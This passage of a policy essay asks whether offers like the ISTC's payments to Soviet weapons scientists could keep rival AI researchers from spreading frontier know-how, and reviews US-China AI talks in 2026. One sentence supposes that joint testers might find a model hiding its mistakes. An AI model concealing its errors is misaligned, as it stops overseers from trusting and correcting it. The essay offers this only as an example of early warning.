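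More than twenty years passed between the Soviet collapse and North Korea's successful test of a missile resembling the R-27, so keeping an engineer in Miass might have denied a buyer a capability for decades. A buyer who only wants to use today's best AI model loses little by failing to recruit a researcher, because a comparable model will probably be available to download within a year. The researcher is worth much more to a buyer who wants to build the next model.

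This depends on companies continuing to publish their models. Mozilla reported that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so a decision in Beijing could matter more. If releases stopped, the other routes would remain, but a lack of people who can train a model would hold newcomers back more than it does now.

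### Which researchers most resemble Russia's in 1992

An offer could be made to China's leading researchers, but it could also be made to researchers in a country whose AI industry might shrink because investors withdrew, chip supplies stopped or a war began, or to specialists anywhere who might help a third state or an armed group. The judgements in the table are approximate.

| Condition | Russia, 1992 | China's leading researchers | Researchers in a shrinking industry | Specialists who might help third states or armed groups |
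|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few and identifiable | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Need money | Yes | No | Some would | Varies |
| Worse buyers want them | Some did | No shared view of who is worse | Possibly | Yes |
| State allows foreign payment | Yes, after a delay | No | Probably | Varies |
| New work displaces the old | Partly | Hardly | If it is outside frontier AI | Partly |
| Knowledge mainly in people | Largely | Partly | Partly | Less and less |

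Specialists who might help an armed group pose the danger most like a sale to Iran or North Korea, but paying them would be the least practical response. Adapting an open-weight model for fraud or hacking takes far less skill than training one, so many people could do it, including students and ordinary programmers, and nobody could list them all. They resemble the guard or pensioner with a drawing to sell more than the weapons designer on an ISTC project.

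AI researchers in a shrinking industry would most resemble the Soviet weapons scientists. A sponsor could check their past work, some would suddenly need an income, and a government that could no longer support them might welcome foreign money. No major AI power is in that position now. Ma and Yang say that Europe is faltering in the competition for top talent, but this is much less severe than the months of unpaid wages in Russia's closed cities.

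Even a severe contraction of the AI industry would probably be easier on its researchers than the Soviet collapse was on weapons scientists. Unlike a bomb designer stuck in a closed city, an unemployed AI researcher could work for almost any software company, often without moving, and might have savings. Researchers who took such jobs would also lose access to large numbers of chips, so their knowledge of how to train frontier models would soon be out of date.

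The nearest match would be a Chinese AI company that failed while its engineers were still under travel restrictions. Like the staff of Arzamas-16, they would need work and could not easily leave. But the Chinese state is far richer than Russia was in 1992, and would probably find them jobs itself rather than let a foreign government pay them.

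## Designing an offer to rival AI researchers

Most proposals for including rivals in AI work would bring in governments or laboratories. Few deal with individual researchers, whom the ISTC paid directly.

### Proposals for joint AI projects

William MacAskill and others at Forethought, a research organisation, have designed a project in which several governments would build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can do almost any economically useful task more cheaply than a person. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls a work in progress, the founders would be the United States and eight allies: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later but would not be a founder, because the author presumes the United States would not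 accept it as one.

Members would need the project's approval to use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model. A country outside the project could be "in good standing" if it kept to the same limit and did not attack members. It would receive cheap access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products and a small share of the profits. All other countries would lose AI-related trade.

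The plan would keep frontier AI from spreading in order to achieve other goals. A project with a monopoly could slow down when development became dangerous, and shared control would make it harder for any one country to dominate the rest.

The plan's model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a worldwide communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the United States and its allies both gained more from it than they would have if the United States had acted alone. The United States began with about 60 percent of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. The system covered the globe by 1969. However, Intelsat is a precedent for including allies rather than rivals, and Washington wanted it partly as a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which launched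 a rival system in 1971. The Soviet system stayed small, but a Chinese rival to the AGI project would not, because China's best open models are only months behind the leading American ones.

In *From Russia With Love*, the economist Stephen Roach proposes that the United States and its rival China set up joint laboratories for large projects such as AI, quantum computing and nuclear fusion, modeled on the International Space Station. He thinks the station lasted because Russia supplied thrust and the United States supplied power, because crews and mission staff became friends, and because leaving would have wasted what each side had spent. He wants the laboratories to improve science and steady relations, and does not present them as a way to stop expertise from spreading.

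A commenter on Roach's essay objected that the station was a bounded project, while AI is also an industry and a military technology. Either partner in an AI laboratory could also copy a trained model's parameters and carry on alone, whereas Russia could not take the station's American solar panels home. To prevent this, Forethought's plan would encrypt the parameters and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. Every founder could also shut down the project's data centres. The encryption might not work, and neither measure could take back what researchers had learned.

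Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) cite the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring where AI specialists work and offering them incentives as well as threatening penalties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, their paper, proposes banning research that advances toward AI far beyond human ability, which would put some of these specialists out of work. The ban is meant to keep every country from creating such AI, including those already in the lead, so it goes further than stopping expertise from spreading. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

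A related treaty text, *Article IX*, would also monitor researchers' whereabouts and let international inspectors interview them. The ISTC never followed its scientists so closely. The article provides for penalties but not for payments like the salaries that made Soviet scientists willing to cooperate.

### Four possible offers

The Russian programmes and the newer proposals suggest four kinds of offer. The terms in the table are illustrative.

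| Offer | Payer | Recipient | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for safety research | A foundation or an international centre like the ISTC | Individual researchers with experience of frontier models | Spend the paid time on agreed safety problems and publish the results |
| Jobs in a joint laboratory | Both governments | Researchers from both countries | Do no other AI work while employed there |
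| State membership | The members of an international project, mainly the United States | The Chinese government | Keep the most capable models, and the know-how to train them, from other countries |
| Emergency support | A fund that several governments pay into beforehand | Researchers who lose their jobs when a national AI industry shrinks | Take no frontier AI work for employers on an agreed list |

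**Grants for safety research.** Suppose a centre pays an engineer at DeepSeek to spend half the year testing whether models will help users break into computer networks. The centre could check time sheets, visit the engineer and read the published results, as the ISTC did. If the grant included computing time, the centre could also check the logs to see whether the engineer had used it to train a commercial model. But it would not know what the engineer did during the other half of the year.

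The most likely failure is that the grants would go to people who already wanted to study safety. The engineers with the most valuable knowledge are busy building the next model, for much more money than the grants would pay. The grants might produce good research and still have almost no effect on who learns to train frontier models.

**Jobs in a joint laboratory.** Compliance would be easier to check in a joint laboratory because it would control its own computers, and colleagues from both countries would see one another's work every day. But researchers might leave with more skill than they brought, as some probably did at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. A contract could forbid them to work on frontier models for two years after leaving, but the laboratory could hardly enforce that against someone who had returned to China. If the laboratory only tested finished models, its staff would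 learn less about training them, but the best researchers might not want to come.

China would join the project as a member state and, in return, agree not to publish or sell its most capable models or help other countries train their own. A violation would be obvious if a Chinese company published a model, but much harder to detect if it sold one privately or if a few engineers quietly advised a foreign government.

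China would probably refuse to join, because membership would give it little power. Under Forethought's plan, votes would be proportional to equity, with 52 percent for the United States, 15 percent for the other founders combined, and up to 23 percent for newcomers to buy. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders' combined 67 percent would be just enough to pass anything they all agreed on, even if China bought every share available to newcomers. Russia had a better position on the ISTC's board, which decided by consensus.

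China might still accept export limits for its own reasons. Quartz (2026) reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to the country's most capable models, and that the United States was considering whether to limit American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Each government could act on its own. But the offer would then achieve nothing extra, since the United States would be rewarding China for something it already intended to do. China might instead keep publishing its models, since Xi Jinping presented his country that same month as the leading advocate of open-source AI.

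**Emergency support.** The fund would have to decide in advance who qualified, so that it could pay people within weeks after they lost their jobs. It could ask former employers to confirm applicants' past work, and ask applicants for proof of their current job before each payment. Monitoring their whereabouts, as *Article IX* proposes, would catch more violations but might deter people from applying.

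Most unemployed AI researchers would soon find ordinary software jobs, so if such a fund paid people for more than a few months, the payments would mainly go to those who posed no risk. The fund would be more useful under the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, because frontier researchers in every participating country would lose their work at the same time. They could still write other software, but only employers breaking the ban would want their rarest skill.

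### What it would cost to match pay

The ISTC never tried to match foreign offers. Doing so for AI researchers would probably require much higher pay, since Toby Walsh has spoken of American offers in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The table compares the cost of paying 1,000 researchers with the size of the ISTC's aid programme, which The Moscow Times put at $1 billion in 2011.

| Yearly pay for each researcher | Basis | Yearly cost for 1,000 | Time taken to spend $1 billion |
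|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | Assumption for an experienced engineer | $500 million | 2 years |
| $10 million | Bottom of Walsh's range | $10 billion | About 5 weeks |
| $100 million | Upper part of Walsh's range | $100 billion | Under 4 days |

The last row is an extreme case. The table lists Walsh's figures as yearly pay, although some offers probably cover several years. It does not adjust for inflation since the 1990s or include the cost of the computers researchers would need to do interesting work.

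A thousand people may also be too many. A note to *Article IX* cites a 2025 interview in which David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model. Paying 150 people $10 million each would cost $1.5 billion a year.

Rich governments could afford that. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and even $10 billion is only 1 percent of that. The harder question is how many of these researchers would otherwise have gone to an employer that worried the sponsor:

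cost of each move prevented = yearly pay ÷ share of recipients who would otherwise have gone

A programme that paid $500,000 to each of 1,000 researchers, only one of whom would otherwise have gone, would spend $500 million to keep that one person. If it instead paid $10 million each to researchers chosen so carefully that half would otherwise have gone, it would spend $20 million for each person it kept. The second approach would pay 20 times as much per researcher but cost one twenty-fifth as much per person kept.

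Both shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real share for AI. An AI researcher who earns $10 million might refuse to work for a dangerous employer at any salary. Another might prefer leading a large training run to earning an extra $1 million, and a grant that matched that person's salary but didn't provide the chips would not keep them.

Even if a payment persuades a researcher to turn down a job, the employer may still get the technology. It can hire someone else or download an open-weight model. It can also raise its offer, using the sponsor's pay scale to see how much it has to beat. A sponsor with limited money should therefore spend some of it on finding out who has received offers, and from whom, before trying to match anyone's pay.

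### Would an offer restrain a rival or help it?

Supporters of inclusion hope that shares, votes or a joint laboratory would give a government a reason to show restraint, as the space station was supposed to do for Russia. But a government that broke the rules on AI might gain military power that it valued more than a share of profits.

Early warning is a more modest but more likely benefit. According to ThePrint, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America thinks a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring AI safety incidents would be an important start, even if the talks achieved little else. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that talks on AI safety would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). People who work together would probably learn more than officials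 who meet twice a year. For example, American and Chinese researchers testing models together might notice that a new model had begun to hide its mistakes, and each group could alert its own government.

But the Chinese would also learn about American models. A list of the ways a model fails is useful both to the people fixing it and to anyone who wants to attack a company that relies on it. Joint work on training would reveal much more, because American engineers would have to share practical skill that a competitor can't download.

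Forethought acknowledges in its comparison of the options that including more countries could make secrets harder to protect, even in a project led by democracies. Hiring Chinese employees would create another problem, because the Chinese government could pressure their relatives at home. The project could give these employees less access, but they would notice, which would make the friendships Roach hopes for harder to form.

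Offers can also reward threats. Forethought suggests that allies could persuade the United States to share control of AGI by threatening to supply China with chip-making equipment or sell it the parameters of their own models. If such a threat won a country a founder's seat, others would learn that the ability to spread AI was worth acquiring. The director at Arzamas-16 who announced an Iraqi offer of $2 billion for a warhead, after his staff had gone unpaid, may have hoped for a similar reward.

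A project could avoid this by publishing fixed terms and refusing to improve them for anyone who made a threat. Forethought's rewards for countries in good standing partly work this way, since a country loses them if it trains a large model without permission. But the plan reserves 10 percent of the equity for these countries and divides half of that equally among them. A small state that could never have trained a frontier model would get the same share of that half as one that had given up a serious programme. This may be fair, but most of the money would not lead to any extra restraint.

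The objections are strongest against a laboratory that trains frontier models and weakest against one that only tests them. Joint testing still carries a risk, but it could provide most of the early warning while giving away much less of the skill the sponsor wants to protect.

### Official talks in late 2026

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the delegations were badly matched. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The governments then had no official talks on AI for two years. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue, as Xiao recounts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

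At their September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to discuss the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments did not say what would count as an incident or what they would tell each other.

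On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen pointed out that neither government had explained how this would work, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military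 AI* (2026).

Competition continued that week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and tariffs are likely to take up much of the meeting.

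The planned exchange on testing leaves some room for safety grants. The governments could begin by letting a few researchers from each country work on shared test questions, with each government paying its own people. That would avoid the objection to foreign salaries, but nobody would be paid to give anything up. China would still have to approve travel for anyone on its restricted list.

A joint laboratory would be much harder to set up. The United States and China renewed their 1979 science agreement in December 2024, but Roach says the new version excludes AI as well as cooperation between universities and private companies. The November chip rules would make it harder still to give Chinese researchers large amounts of computing power. The governments would have to reverse several recent decisions before the laboratory could hire staff.

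Full membership of an international project seems unachievable while Trump opposes global regulation of AI. The US and China could still discuss matching export limits in their dialogue. Brookings lists open-source models, Chinese access to American models and chip controls among the issues the two sides need to address. In a limited bargain, each government might restrict the release of models that could help with serious cyberattacks. This wouldn't require a shared project, and both governments have been considering restrictions of their own.

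Either government would also need officials who could manage the details. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow up, the two leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". The ISTC faced a similar problem when ministries took months to clear proposals the board was ready to fund.

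The talks do not cover emergency support, and neither the United States nor China needs it now. Other governments could still set up a small fund for researchers outside those two countries. They could agree in advance on who would qualify, how to check past work and which employers to list, and hold most of the money until an AI industry shrank. The ISTC took two years to open after its founders proposed it, and an unemployed AI researcher would probably find another job much sooner than that.
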